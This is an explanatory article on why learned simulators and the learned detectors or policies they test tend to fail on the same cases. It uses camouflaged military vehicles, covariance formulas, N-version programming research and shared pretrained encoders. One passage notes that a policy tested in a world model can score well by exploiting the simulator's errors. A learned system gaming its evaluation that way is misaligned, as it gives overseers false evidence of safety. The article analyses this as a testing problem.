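# Common-mode errors between learned simulators and the learned systems they test

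## Learned simulators and the systems they test

Common-mode errors, in the testing of machine-learning systems, are errors that a simulator and the system it tests make in the same situations because of a common cause. Even unrelated models sometimes err on the same case by chance, so errors are considered common-mode when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent. The name comes from reliability engineering, where a common-mode failure disables both a machine and its backup, as when a flood stops two pumps. In testing, the danger is a hidden failure, which is a case that the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality.

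The problem is fairly new, because simulators used to consist mostly of equations and hand-built scenery. An engineer wrote down the aerodynamics and an artist modelled the trees, and there was no particular reason for their mistakes to match those of a neural network trained on photographs. Simulators now contain learned parts, and so does the system under test, which is the learned perception model or control policy being evaluated. A perception model turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a box around each vehicle in an image. A policy is a learned rule for choosing actions from observations, such as how hard to brake given the view from the front camera.

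### The learned parts of a simulator

A learned simulator component is any part of a simulator that developers fitted to data instead of writing from equations. Some of these components rebuild real places from recordings. The simplest way to test driving software offline is to replay a recorded drive, but replay stops working once the software does something the original driver did not. If the software steers a metre to the left, the recorded images show the road from the wrong position. *Introducing Neural Sim* describes Applied Intuition's solution, a product that reconstructs a 3D scene from drive logs so that a computer can render it from new positions. One of the techniques, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts their position, size and colour until the rendered views match the recorded ones.

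Applied Intuition (2025) reports running thousands of these simulations a day on its own self-driving system, and lists defence among the uses. It measures realism partly by comparing each reconstruction with the original log and by checking how the driving software processes the reconstructed scene. These comparisons are useful, but they need a recorded original, and the views that matter most in a test are often ones no camera recorded. *UAVTwin* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Maryland and the US Army Research Laboratory, rebuilds backgrounds for drones in the same way and places synthetic people in them, though to produce training images rather than tests.

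A diffusion model can generate a picture of a scene that never existed. It starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains, guided by a text prompt or an input such as an outline drawing. Nobody has to build a 3D model of a vehicle or the woods behind it, but the vehicle's appearance depends on the pictures the model learned from.

A world model predicts what happens next, often as video, given the current situation and an action. Examples are GAIA-1, for driving, and Cosmos, for machines that act in the physical world. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the real process as $w_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid w_t, a_t)$, where the next state of the world, $w_{t+1}$, depends on the present state $w_t$, the action $a_t$ and chance. A camera records only part of $w_t$, so the model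 forms its own summary of the state from video, and that summary generally differs from the real state. Wu and colleagues list the evaluation of policies among the applications. The policy picks an action, the world model produces the frames that would follow, and the policy reacts to those frames, in a loop that involves no real vehicle. A policy may then score well by relying on the simulator's errors, which researchers call exploitation, and that score does not carry over to reality.

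The clearest defence example is a programme on autonomous air combat beyond visual range run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements* (AIR) lists two technical areas: models that "automatically improve with more data", and AI methods for carrying out tactics in uncertain and changing conditions. BAE Systems will use machine learning to build simulation models of existing sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons under a $4 million contract, according to Design Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program*. Warrior Maven's *DARPA Lockheed Team Up for AI Enabled Weapons Drones* reports that Lockheed Martin has a similar task, building surrogate models, which are fast learned stand-ins for something slower or more detailed. The autonomy goes first into crewed F-16s and later into an uncrewed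 combat aircraft, according to DVIDS's *AIR* (2026).

Whether a learned simulator and the system it tests make the same errors depends on what they share. Developing them in one programme is not enough. If engineers fitted a radar model and trained the piloting software on recordings from the same flights, a jamming technique absent from those flights would be missing from both.

A simulator and the system it tests can easily share a pretrained network, because few teams train a large network from scratch. An encoder is a network that turns an image or other input into a list of numbers (features) for later stages. A backbone is a large pretrained network, sometimes an encoder, that developers reuse as the base of a more specialised model. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) from Dutch and Swedish defence research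 institutes, describes detectors whose backbone is an image encoder trained on pictures together with text, with extra modules that process its features. A simulator's developer could reuse the same encoder. A model's lineage is the record of the pretrained weights, datasets and labelling tools used to make it.

Two models with separate lineages may still resemble each other because of inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. If every tank in the training photographs has a visible gun barrel, a network could identify the tanks equally well by their long barrels or by their overall shape. Its inductive bias partly determines which pattern it uses, and the difference shows only when a tank's barrel is covered.

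### When a simulated pass counts as evidence

The US Department of Defense requires a simulation to be verified, validated, and accredited before the department relies on it. Verification determines that the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications, validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use, and accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for a specific purpose (DoD, 2024). For a simulator of camera images, verification would catch a sun that shines from the wrong side of the sky. Validation, which is harder, would establish whether the rendered vehicles resemble real ones closely enough for a particular detector and mission. The purpose matters because a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others (DoD, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational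 Test and Evaluation*, 2024).

Suppose a drone's detector has to find vehicles in camera images, including camouflaged ones. Real photographs of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, so the testers generate images, and the detector passes on a thousand of them. How strongly this suggests that the detector works depends on how a bad detector would have done on the same images. If the vehicles are all in plain view, a detector that cannot find camouflaged vehicles passes too, so the result does not help distinguish it from a good one. Ten thousand more images from the same generator would not help either. Testers need to know the probability that the system passes in simulation given that it would fail in reality, and a general realism score does not measure this.

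Little research has been done on testing detectors with generated images. Hofmeijer and colleagues found far less work on synthetic images for testing detectors than for training them. They cite results in which simulated tests reproduced many of the performance trends from real ones, but they add that any conclusion depends on how representative and faithful the simulation is. Matching trends are also weaker evidence than matching results on individual images, because a detector may do worse in fog than in sunshine both in reality and in simulation but miss different vehicles in each.

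### Three kinds of simulator error

Every simulator is wrong about something. What counts is what the error does to the test result.

A learned simulator's errors often don't affect the test result. If the generator makes the grass too green or gives the clouds a shape that never occurs, the detector may still find or miss the vehicle just as it would in a real scene.

Other errors raise false alarms, where the system fails in simulation but would work in reality. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used image-editing models to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles. Their quality filter had to catch pictures in which the software had enlarged or removed a vehicle's gun barrel. A detector that misidentified the vehicle type in such a picture might still identify the real vehicle correctly. False alarms cost money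 and can delay a good system, but engineers investigate failures and can spot the missing barrel when they open the image.

A failure stays hidden when the simulator is wrong in the same situations where the system is weak. The test records a pass, so nobody has a reason to investigate. This can happen occasionally without a common cause, but a common cause makes it more frequent in the situations that the system handles worst.

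| Effect of the simulator's error | In reality | In simulation | What testers notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Pass or fail | The same result | Nothing, and the verdict is right |
| False alarm | Pass | Fail | A failure to investigate |
| Hidden failure | Fail | Pass | Nothing, and the verdict is wrong |

Overall scores can hide the difference. A detector might miss twenty of a hundred vehicles in reality and also miss twenty in simulation, but fifteen of the simulated misses could be vehicles it would detect in reality. The simulation would then reveal only five of the twenty real misses, even though the totals match. To find this out, testers need paired trials, in which they run the same situation in reality and in simulation and compare the results case by case.

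### The camouflaged vehicle

In the drone example, the trouble starts with a shortage of photographs. Camouflaged objects are hard to find and to photograph, as Yang, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Rethinking Camouflage Image Generation towards a Training-Free Paradigm*, point out, and image collections hold correspondingly few of them. So the property that makes a vehicle hard to detect also keeps it out of the pictures from which detectors and generators learn. (A photographer who does get a shot of a tank under a net was probably standing close enough for the tank to be plain to see.)

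A tester asks the generator for a picture of a tank under a camouflage net at the edge of a wood. The generator was trained on many pictures of tanks, nets and woods, but hardly any in which a net hides a tank well. It produces a tank in the middle of the frame with a net draped over it, the outline still clear and the barrel sticking out. The detector was trained on similar pictures and relies on the barrel, turret and outline. All three are visible, so it finds the tank, and the tester records a pass. At a real wood, where the net breaks up the outline and shadow covers the barrel, the same detector misses the tank.

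A generated picture can be photorealistic and still be too easy a test, so a person who inspected it might well approve it. *SeamCam* (2026), a method for scoring camouflage, treats looking realistic and being hard to detect as separate requirements for a generated object.

Several findings suggest that generators do err in this direction. Yang and colleagues observe that ordinary image generation keeps or increases the distinctness of the main object, so a fish placed sensibly in water may still stand out. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator and a detector on the same photographs, using 8 or 24 of each of 15 vehicle types. When they asked for a Boxer armoured vehicle in three-quarter view, partly hidden behind boulders, the picture followed neither instruction properly.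 Across many samples, the generator tended to produce frontal or slightly sideways views. Fokkinga and colleagues think this tendency matched their real test photographs, which came from the web, fairly well. If so, a check against those photographs would not have revealed it.

*Text-guided Controllable Diffusion for Realistic Camouflage Images Generation* (2025) reports that even a generator specialised in camouflage can fail on objects missing from its training data, for which it falls back on its general-purpose base model. It can also fail on small objects, which are the normal case for a drone.

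Stein and colleagues tested a detector like the one in the example. They trained it on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which measures from 0 to 100 how well a detector finds each vehicle, identifies its type and places the box around it. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 real photographs of camouflaged ones. Most of the 303 photographs were close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicle remained visible and the hard part was telling one type from another. In drone images, finding the vehicle is also hard, so the figure does not transfer directly to them.

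In the same experiments, both editing models produced plausible foliage and netting from a text prompt, but neither reliably reproduced multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering. Stein and colleagues think this is probably because general image collections contain almost none of it. Adding one generator's pictures to the training set raised the detector's score on foliage from 54.1 to 74.2. The score on multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9, a drop small enough to be noise between training runs. After the researchers tuned that generator on 14 pairs of multi-spectral images, the score on multi-spectral camouflage reached 79.8. The generator had evidently lacked examples, and a few were enough to correct much of the problem.

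Stein and colleagues made their pictures for training, as did Fokkinga and colleagues, so neither group observed a hidden failure. The detector and the generators also had different weaknesses. The detector lost the most points on foliage and netting, where the generated pictures were plausible and might have exposed the problem if used as a test. The generators did worst on multi-spectral camouflage, where the detector lost only about 11 points. A gap in the training data of both models makes their errors more likely to coincide, but does not guarantee that they will.

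## The probability that a simulator hides a real failure

In the camouflaged tank example, the simulator was too easy in the same kind of scene where the detector was weak. How much this distorts a test depends on how often such scenes come up and how closely the two weaknesses overlap.

Let $x$ be a situation, such as a tank under a net at the edge of a wood at dusk. This description doesn't specify the exact viewing angle or the wind in the net, so the detector may find the tank one evening and miss it the next. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the system fails in reality in situation $x$. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the simulator hides such a failure, meaning that the system passes the simulated version of $x$ given that it would fail the real one.

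The probability of a hidden failure in situation $x$ is then $m(x)h(x)$. This holds without any assumption of independence, because $h(x)$ already takes the real failure as given. The rate for a whole test is the average of this product over all situations, each weighted by how often the system will meet it in use:

$$E[m \cdot h] = E[m]\,E[h] + \mathrm{Cov}(m,h)$$

Here $E$ means the average over situations. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(m,h) = E[(m - E[m])(h - E[h])]$. Multiplying out the brackets gives $E[m \cdot h] - E[m]E[h]$, and adding $E[m]E[h]$ to both sides gives the formula.

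$E[m]$ is the real failure rate. $E[h]$ is the simulator's average hiding rate, with each situation weighted by how common it is, regardless of how often the system fails there. Their product would be the rate of hidden failures if the simulator's errors were uncorrelated with the system's weaknesses. The covariance corrects for any correlation between them. It is positive if the simulator tends to hide failures in the situations where the system fails most, and zero if either $m$ or $h$ is the same everywhere.

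### A worked example

Say that 90% of situations are easy, with $m = 0.01$ and $h = 0.05$, and 10% are hard, with $m = 0.4$ and $h = 0.8$. Ten thousand situations then produce these average counts, if the simulator raises no false alarms:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Real failures | 90 | 400 | 490 |
| Failures the simulator hides | 4.5 | 320 | 324.5 |
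| Failures the test reveals | 85.5 | 80 | 165.5 |

The real failure rate is 4.9% and the average hiding rate is 12.5%, so if the two were independent, the simulator would hide a real failure in 0.6% of situations. The true figure is 3.2%, and the difference is the covariance between the two. The simulator therefore hides about two thirds of the real failures, and the failure rate measured in the test is 1.7%.

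To correct the simulated failure rate of 1.7%, the tester needs the hiding rate among actual failures, $E[m \cdot h]/E[m]$, which is 66%. This is about five times the average hiding rate of 12.5% because more than four fifths of the failures happen in hard situations. Correcting with the average rate instead, by dividing 1.7% by 0.875, gives 1.9%, which is still less than half the true failure rate.

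The test also misdirects repairs. Hard situations cause 400 of the 490 real failures but slightly less than half of the simulated ones, so an engineer who read only the simulated results would split the repair work about evenly between hard and easy situations.

Hidden failures also weaken standard statistical guarantees. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that about 4,600 trials without a failure give 99% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in a thousand. If the trials are simulated and the simulator hides two thirds of real failures, the same result supports a limit of only about three in a thousand. The tester would need to learn the two-thirds figure from another source to state even that limit.

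### Programs written several times over

The formula comes from research on programming errors. To guard against faults in critical software, engineers had separate teams write the same program from the same specification, then ran all the versions together and took the majority answer. They called this N-version programming. A variant with two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish railways used another, in which signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The method was attractive because two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs, independently of each other, fail together only once in a million.

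Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why separate teams do not guarantee this. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program, and let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion whose version would fail on input $x$. Two programmers picked at random, working in complete isolation, both fail on a given input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, that becomes

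$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

This variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So even programs from perfectly isolated teams should fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Both coins have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time rather than 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

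The discrepancy grows when failures are rare and concentrated. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, nearly 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail, which gives a single program a failure rate of 2 in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would cut that rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but with the assumed variation in difficulty across inputs, it cuts the rate by about two. Eckhardt and Lee chose this variation for illustration because they had hardly any data on how difficulty varies in real programming.

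Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random test cases. They used a different set of cases for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the common faults. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference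 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the faults behind this were subtle. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is zero. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, and the students gave surprisingly similar accounts in a questionnaire of which parts had been difficult.

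The result covers one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it holds for all software. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Redundancy still helped in the experiment, but much less than multiplying the programs' failure probabilities would suggest. According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three of the programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs.

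Knight and Leveson had another reason to care about independence, which is similar to the problem with simulators. Advocates of writing a program twice had proposed running both versions on huge numbers of cases and assuming that the output was correct wherever they agreed. This would save working out the right answers by hand, but a fault common to both versions would pass every time.

A simulator is not a second attempt at the same program, though, so a single difficulty function does not fit it. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and the chance that both programs fail becomes

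$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

With $m$ in place of $\theta_A$ and $h$ in place of $\theta_B$, this is the formula for hidden failures.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one method copes well with the inputs that defeat the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. A simulator could have the same effect by rendering better camouflage than any real crew could manage. Suppose the simulator in the worked example hid 13.5% of failures in easy situations and 3.5% in hard ones. The average hiding rate would still be 12.5%, but hidden failures would fall from 3.2% of situations to under 0.3%, less than half the rate expected under independence.

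A tester who knew that the covariance was negative could treat the independence figure as a safe upper limit. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They cite calculations by Littlewood and Miller that gave a positive correlation for the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one for another experiment, which they call rather contrived.

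### Difficulty as a baseline

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers shared only the task, yet their programs still failed on the same inputs. The same can happen with a simulator and a detector that have no network, dataset or developer in common. Thick smoke makes a vehicle hard to see, and it is also hard to simulate, even for an engineer who writes the equations by hand. Two teams working separately will each end up with few photographs of well-hidden tanks. A positive covariance therefore does not prove that the two systems share parts, and the effect of sharing has to be measured as the covariance beyond what difficulty alone produces.

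Without that baseline, correlated errors between learned models are hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several types of model, from linear regression to neural networks, to predict Californian house prices. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors. But all the models had learned from the same data, so the correlation could reflect unusual houses, shared data or both.

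One remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty and look for the correlation that remains after accounting for it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) did this for language models, comparing an analysis that treated all questions as equally hard with one that gave each question its own difficulty. Allowing for difficulty shrank the correlations substantially, and for some pairs of models the correlation went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

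Correcting for difficulty can remove part of the dependence that researchers are trying to find. If they estimate difficulty from the scores of models that all learned from the same pictures, a camouflage pattern missing from those pictures will seem inherently difficult. A fairer baseline would include people, or models with separate training histories, because they might recognize the pattern easily.

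In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities. Their average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others, so the cause was common to nearly all of them. It could be the questions themselves or similar training text. Removing questions with suspect answers changed the errors by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause.

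Two models giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence of a common cause than both merely being wrong, because a hard question may have several wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Difficulty can hardly explain such close agreement, but no public statement connects the two models.

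### Separating difficulty from sharing

*When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the mathematics to teams that are not isolated. It covers common influences, which are uncertain factors that affect both developments, such as a correction to the specification or a shared set of test cases. For a simulator and a detector, a common influence could be an encoder that both teams reuse.

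To apply their result, let $g(x)$ be the chance that the simulator makes situation $x$ too easy, whether or not the system would fail in reality. Let $m_B(x)$ and $g_B(x)$ be the same chances as $m(x)$ and $g(x)$ once the developers have settled on encoder $B$. If the two errors are independent for any given encoder, the probability that both occur in situation $x$ is

$$m(x)\,g(x) + \mathrm{Cov}_B\big(m_B(x),\, g_B(x)\big)$$

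This covariance is taken across the encoders the developers might have chosen, with the situation held fixed, so differences in difficulty between situations cannot produce it.

Invented numbers for the hard situations in the worked example show the effect. Suppose that half of the available encoders confuse netting with foliage. A detector built on one of these misses the vehicle 70% of the time, and a simulator built on one makes the vehicle too easy to detect 85% of the time. With the other encoders, the rates are 10% and 45%. The averages are 40% and 65%, so if the two teams pick encoders separately, the simulator hides a failure in $0.4 \times 0.65$, or 26%, of hard situations. If they use the same encoder, it hides a failure in 32% of them, which is the average of $0.7 \times 0.85$ and $0.1 \times 0.45$ and matches the $0.4 \times 0.8$ in the worked example.

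If the encoder makes no difference in easy situations, the hidden failures divide up as follows:

| Source | Hidden failures, as a share of all situations |
|---|---|
| Coincidence that independence would predict | 0.5% |
| Situations hard for both | 2.1% |
| Shared encoder | 0.6% |
| Total | 3.2% |

Giving the simulator an unrelated encoder would lower the total to 2.6%, but the test would still miss more than half of the real failures. In this example, a tester who attributed the whole covariance to the shared encoder would greatly overestimate the benefit of replacing it. With other numbers, the shared encoder could easily be the largest contributor to the total.

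Common influences can also help. Salako and Strigini give the example of a manager who lets two teams choose any algorithms they like, as long as they differ. The teams' choices then depend on each other, and the manager hopes their programs will fail on different inputs. Correcting an error in a shared specification may also make both programs more reliable, even if it makes their remaining failures more alike.

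### A shared random backbone

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider $k$ classifiers, which are models that assign each input to a category. Different developers have fine-tuned them (trained them further for their own use) from one pretrained backbone. Let $q_{x,B}$ be the chance that a classifier built on backbone $B$ misclassifies input $x$. If the fine-tuning runs are independent given the backbone, all $k$ classifiers misclassify $x$ with probability $E_B[q_{x,B}^k]$. If each developer had started from a separately trained backbone, the probability would be $(E_B[q_{x,B}])^k$, which is never larger.

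Jensen's inequality settles which is larger. For a curve that bends upwards, as squares and cubes of positive numbers do, the average of the curve's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Hence

$$E_B[q_{x,B}^k] \ge \big(E_B[q_{x,B}]\big)^k$$

The two encoders in the example have error rates of 70% and 10%. Two detectors both miss the vehicle 16% of the time if they use separate encoders, and 25% of the time if they share one. With three detectors, the figures are about 6% and 17%. For two models, the gap is the variance of $q_{x,B}$, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, but with variation between backbones instead of inputs. Sharing a backbone raises the chance that all the models fail together unless every backbone gives the same error rate on that input.

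The inequality compares draws from the same pool of backbones, so it does not show that sharing a backbone is always worse. Two detectors on one excellent backbone may fail together less often than two on separate mediocre ones. The inequality also averages over the backbones that might be chosen, when their weaknesses are still unknown. Once the backbone is fixed, there is no such average to take, and Cohen and colleagues treat the backbone as part of the learning method. In the example, two detectors on a known good encoder both miss the vehicle 1% of the time, and two on a known bad one both miss it 49% of the time. Repeating only the fine-tuning cannot generally fix a blind spot that comes from the backbone.

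The guarantee no longer holds if one of the classifiers is replaced with a generator. The generator's relevant error is producing a picture that is easier than reality, and the probability of that error, $g_B(x)$, need not rise and fall with the detector's error rate, $m_B(x)$. The average of a square therefore becomes the average of a product, $E_B[m_B(x)g_B(x)]$, which can be larger or smaller than the product of the averages.

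An encoder that confuses netting with foliage might make a detector miss well-hidden tanks. It might also leave a generator unable to tell a well-hidden tank from a badly hidden one, so that it draws the badly hidden kind, which is more common. This is the case with 32% hidden failures. An encoder that represents vehicles poorly might instead lead the generator to draw a blurred tank, which the detector misses just as it would miss the real one. The test then reveals the weakness, though partly by luck. If the bad encoders made the picture too easy 45% of the time and the good ones 85%, sharing an encoder would reduce hidden failures in hard situations from 26% to 20%.

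The assumption of independent fine-tuning is also harder to defend here. Two classifiers can come from separate training runs, but the same detector would process both the generated picture and images of the real tank. If its training went badly, it may fail on both, and the simulator is then less likely to hide the failure than the calculation with $g_B$ suggests. The original formula avoids this problem because $h(x)$ is conditional on the real failure. However, estimating $h(x)$ requires paired trials, and attributing any part of it to the encoder requires a second simulator built on an unrelated encoder.

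## Shared pretrained networks

A simulator and the system it tests share an encoder most directly when both process images through it. For example, a company might test a drone policy in a world model that uses the same encoder. The simulated drone approaches a power line, which is only a pixel or two wide from a distance. If the encoder's output omits such thin lines, the world model predicts video of open sky, the policy flies straight ahead, and the simulator records no collision. In reality, the policy also fails to detect the line, and the drone hits it. If only the policy failed to detect the line, the simulated drone would crash and the testers would discover the problem.

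Developers often keep a pretrained encoder frozen, which means that they train only the stages after it. Let $\phi(x)$ be the encoder's features for image $x$, and let $f$ be whatever the developers add. Then for any two images $x$ and $x'$,

$$\phi(x) = \phi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(x)) = f(\phi(x'))$$

If the pretrained network produces the same features for sky with and without a power line, training the later stages cannot teach the policy to tell the two apart. Real features are seldom identical, but the difference can be too small for the later stages to learn from.

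### Where a shared network can enter

The simplest place to use a pretrained network is as the detector's backbone, where the information it discards depends on what it was trained for. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points out that encoders trained to recognise the content of a picture often lack colour and texture information. Camouflage works largely through colour and texture, so a detector built on such an encoder may have little information for spotting a net that is slightly the wrong green. The loss can't be seen in the detector's output, which is "no vehicle" whether the wood is empty or the encoder discarded the evidence of a vehicle.

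A generator may use a pretrained text encoder, which turns the prompt into features that guide the picture. NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos-Predict2 uses one called T5-XXL, according to *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA and Stanford University. If a text encoder produces nearly the same features for "a truck half hidden by a wall" and "a truck beside a wall", the generator will draw much the same picture for both, probably the easier one. Some detectors and robot policies also take text instructions, and those with the same encoder would confuse the two descriptions in the same way. The system's answer would then match the picture, but neither would match what the tester asked for.

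Many diffusion models use an encoder to compress images, run the diffusion process on the compressed version, and use a decoder to turn the result back into pixels. In Cosmos-Predict2, after the first frame, the encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels over four frames, or 768 colour values, into 16 numbers. A power line could disappear at this step, and a policy that receives its camera images through the same encoder would lose it too.

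Some developers use a recognition encoder for this compression, because diffusion models learn its features easily. Liu and colleagues used DINOv3, which was trained on unlabeled pictures. Pictures rebuilt from such features alone are visibly degraded, so they added a small second encoder to supply the missing detail. This restored the pictures almost completely while changing the DINOv3 features very little. It helps only the generator, because a detector that still uses the original DINOv3 features doesn't receive the added detail.

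A pretrained network can also shape a generator without being part of it. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and a perceptual loss compares the features of a generated picture with those of a real one, often alongside a comparison of pixels. Representation alignment makes a similar comparison inside the generator. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Align the Pair, Not the Sample*, write the alignment loss as

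$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\big(1 - \cos(P(h_p),\, T_p)\big)$$

Here $h_p$ is the generator's internal description of patch $p$ of the image, $T_p$ is the frozen encoder's description of the target image at that patch, and $P$ is a small network that converts one format to the other. The loss is zero when the two descriptions point in the same direction. An error that leaves the encoder's features unchanged adds nothing to this loss, so minimizing the loss does not correct it, and a detector with the same backbone would not react to it either. The developers discard $P$ after training and the finished generator runs without the encoder, so a list of the generator's parts would not include the encoder, and a lineage record has to cover training losses too.

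The same network may then measure realism. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, supplied the alignment targets and was also one of five encoders whose scores they averaged to judge the results. A good DINOv2 score is weak evidence in this case, because DINOv2 will again miss any error it missed during alignment.

Finally, a pretrained network may judge the run. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the component that decides whether the robot succeeded is attached to the world model that generates the video. If the world model's features do not record whether the gripper touched the cup, the video may show the cup rising anyway, and the judge may count the run as a success. *World-VLA-Loop* trains the two together because this encourages the world model to distinguish successful actions from failed ones.

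Sharing an encoder can even make a test more faithful. If a detector receives the scene only through $\phi$, errors that leave $\phi(x)$ unchanged cannot affect its answer, so they are harmless in the sense used earlier. A simulator that reproduced the right features for every scene would reproduce all the detector's hits and misses. This does not hold when the simulator must also predict consequences, as with the power line, or when the detector has other sources of information. Nor does it hold when developers match only the average features of a collection of images, which is roughly what the standard realism score measures.

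### The Fréchet distance

To calculate this score, researchers pass thousands of real and generated images through an encoder. For each set they record the mean of the features, $\mu$, and their covariance, $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the features vary and which ones vary together. The Fréchet distance between the real set $r$ and the generated set $g$ is

$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

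where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is just $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A smaller distance means that the two sets are more alike. When the encoder is Inception, an older image classifier, the result is called the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID.

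The distance can be zero even when a test is badly wrong. Suppose the only feature is how clearly a vehicle's outline stands out, and a detector misses every vehicle scoring below 1. A tenth of real vehicles score 0 and the rest score 10, which gives a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. A generator whose vehicles follow a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation is at distance zero from reality. Yet the detector misses 10% of real vehicles and only about 0.4% of generated ones. The encoder measures the right property, but the distance doesn't reflect the shortage of hard cases because it compares only the mean and spread.

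### Generators trained to match an encoder

A blind spot in the encoder is a separate problem. In 2026, several groups measured it by training generators to reduce the Fréchet distance or something close to it, then scoring the generated images with both the encoder used in training and encoders held out of training.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, started with one generator of everyday pictures and trained separate copies to match real photographs as measured by different encoders. They divided each distance between generated pictures and real photographs by the distance the same encoder gives for held-out real photographs, so real photographs score 1 and higher scores are worse. Of the encoders in the table below, MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, while SigLIP and CLIP were trained on pictures paired with text.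 None of these copies was trained using CLIP.

| Encoder matched in training | Inception score | MAE score | SigLIP score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |
| All three | 0.56 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 |

When measured with Inception, the copy trained on Inception was closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. When measured with CLIP, it was 21 times as far away as real photographs, hardly better than the original. Training to match MAE or SigLIP made the Inception score worse than it was before training. People who compared pictures side by side still preferred real photographs to those from the best generator tested, so pictures could score below 1 and still be distinguishable from real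 ones.

In this family of generators, training on Inception slightly improved the other scores. In another family, JiT, at all three model sizes, the same training improved FID but worsened the average over six encoders. For the smallest model, FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76 while the six-encoder average rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The trained models also had to produce a picture in one step instead of fifty. This could have hurt them, but it does not fully explain the worse average, because one-step versions trained on three encoders lowered the average to 5.53.

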